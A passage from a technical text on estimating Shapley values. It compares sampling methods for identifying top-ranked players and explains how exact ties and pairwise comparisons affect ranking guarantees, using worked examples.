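CMCS@K needed the fewest evaluations in nine of the ten games, 9 to 25 per cent fewer than SHAP@k with random orders. But in six of the ten games, even CMCS@K needed more evaluations than evaluating every coalition once, which would have given the exact ranking. Meeting the guarantee takes fewer evaluations than exact computation only when the group is large enough or the gap at the border is wide enough.

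Kolpaczki and colleagues leave KernelSHAP out of this test because it does not provide confidence bounds. That is true of its standard program, but Covert and Lee's method of calculating the spread across batches would give approximate bounds.

In *Provably Stable Feature Rankings with SHAP and LIME* (2024), Jeremy Goldwasser and Giles Hooker apply hypothesis tests to finished Shapley value estimates, from KernelSHAP or from random orders, to find how many of the top positions are reliable. They also describe methods that keep sampling until the first k players are in the right order with a chosen probability.

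We can apply the same idea to the reference values for the 69-member network by testing each member against the next in the ranking. The gap is about 27 standard errors between ranks 1 and 2, about 6 between ranks 2 and 3, and about 34 between ranks 3 and 4, but the test does not separate ranks 4 and 5. So 22.356 million orders establish the exact ranking of only the first three members, although a few hundred orders are enough to identify the top ten as a group.

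### Exact ties

If two players have the same Shapley value, $\Delta=0$ and the formula gives no finite number of orders. An estimator still assigns them slightly different values, and their ranking may change with each new sample.

Ties are common because the symmetry axiom gives interchangeable players the same value. In the airport game with 101 aircraft, the five that need the longest runway tie for first place, so there is no unique top three. Ackölf and Sparks treat seven databases as players and measure how much each helps to rank semiconductors. Two databases from the same provider rank the semiconductor families in the same order and share the highest Shapley value, 0.054, so this game has a well-defined top two but no single best database.

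A measure of ranking errors should not penalise an estimator for breaking a tie either way. Kolpaczki and colleagues therefore count a set of k players as correct if its total Shapley value is as high as that of any other set of k players, so in a vote among equal players every such set is correct. The inclusion–exclusion error handles ties automatically, since swapping players of equal value does not change it. SHAP@k needs a positive $\varepsilon$ to deal with ties, because the intervals of two tied players normally keep overlapping however narrow they become.

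Comparing two players directly can reveal some ties. By the formula in the regression proof, the gap between the Shapley values of players $i$ and $j$ is the average change in worth when $i$ takes $j$'s place in a random coalition, with every size equally likely. Each comparison takes only two evaluations. If the players are interchangeable, every comparison gives exactly zero, whereas a random order can give them quite different contributions.

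The direct comparison can also help when there is no tie. In the three-player game, replacing player 3 with player 1 raises the worth by 1 whether or not player 2 is present ($1-0$ and $5-4$). A single comparison therefore gives the exact gap between their Shapley values, which random orders estimate with a variance of 25.7. For players 1 and 2, the change is −2 without player 3 and 3 with player 3, so the variance is 6.25, only slightly below the 6.9 for random orders.

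Players can also tie without being interchangeable. Suppose player 1 adds 1 to any coalition, and players 2 and 3 together add 2, but only if both are present. All three have a Shapley value of 1. Replacing player 2 with player 1 changes a coalition's worth by 1 if player 3 is absent and by −1 if player 3 is present. These changes average zero, but none of them is zero, so one cannot distinguish this tie from a very small gap by sampling.
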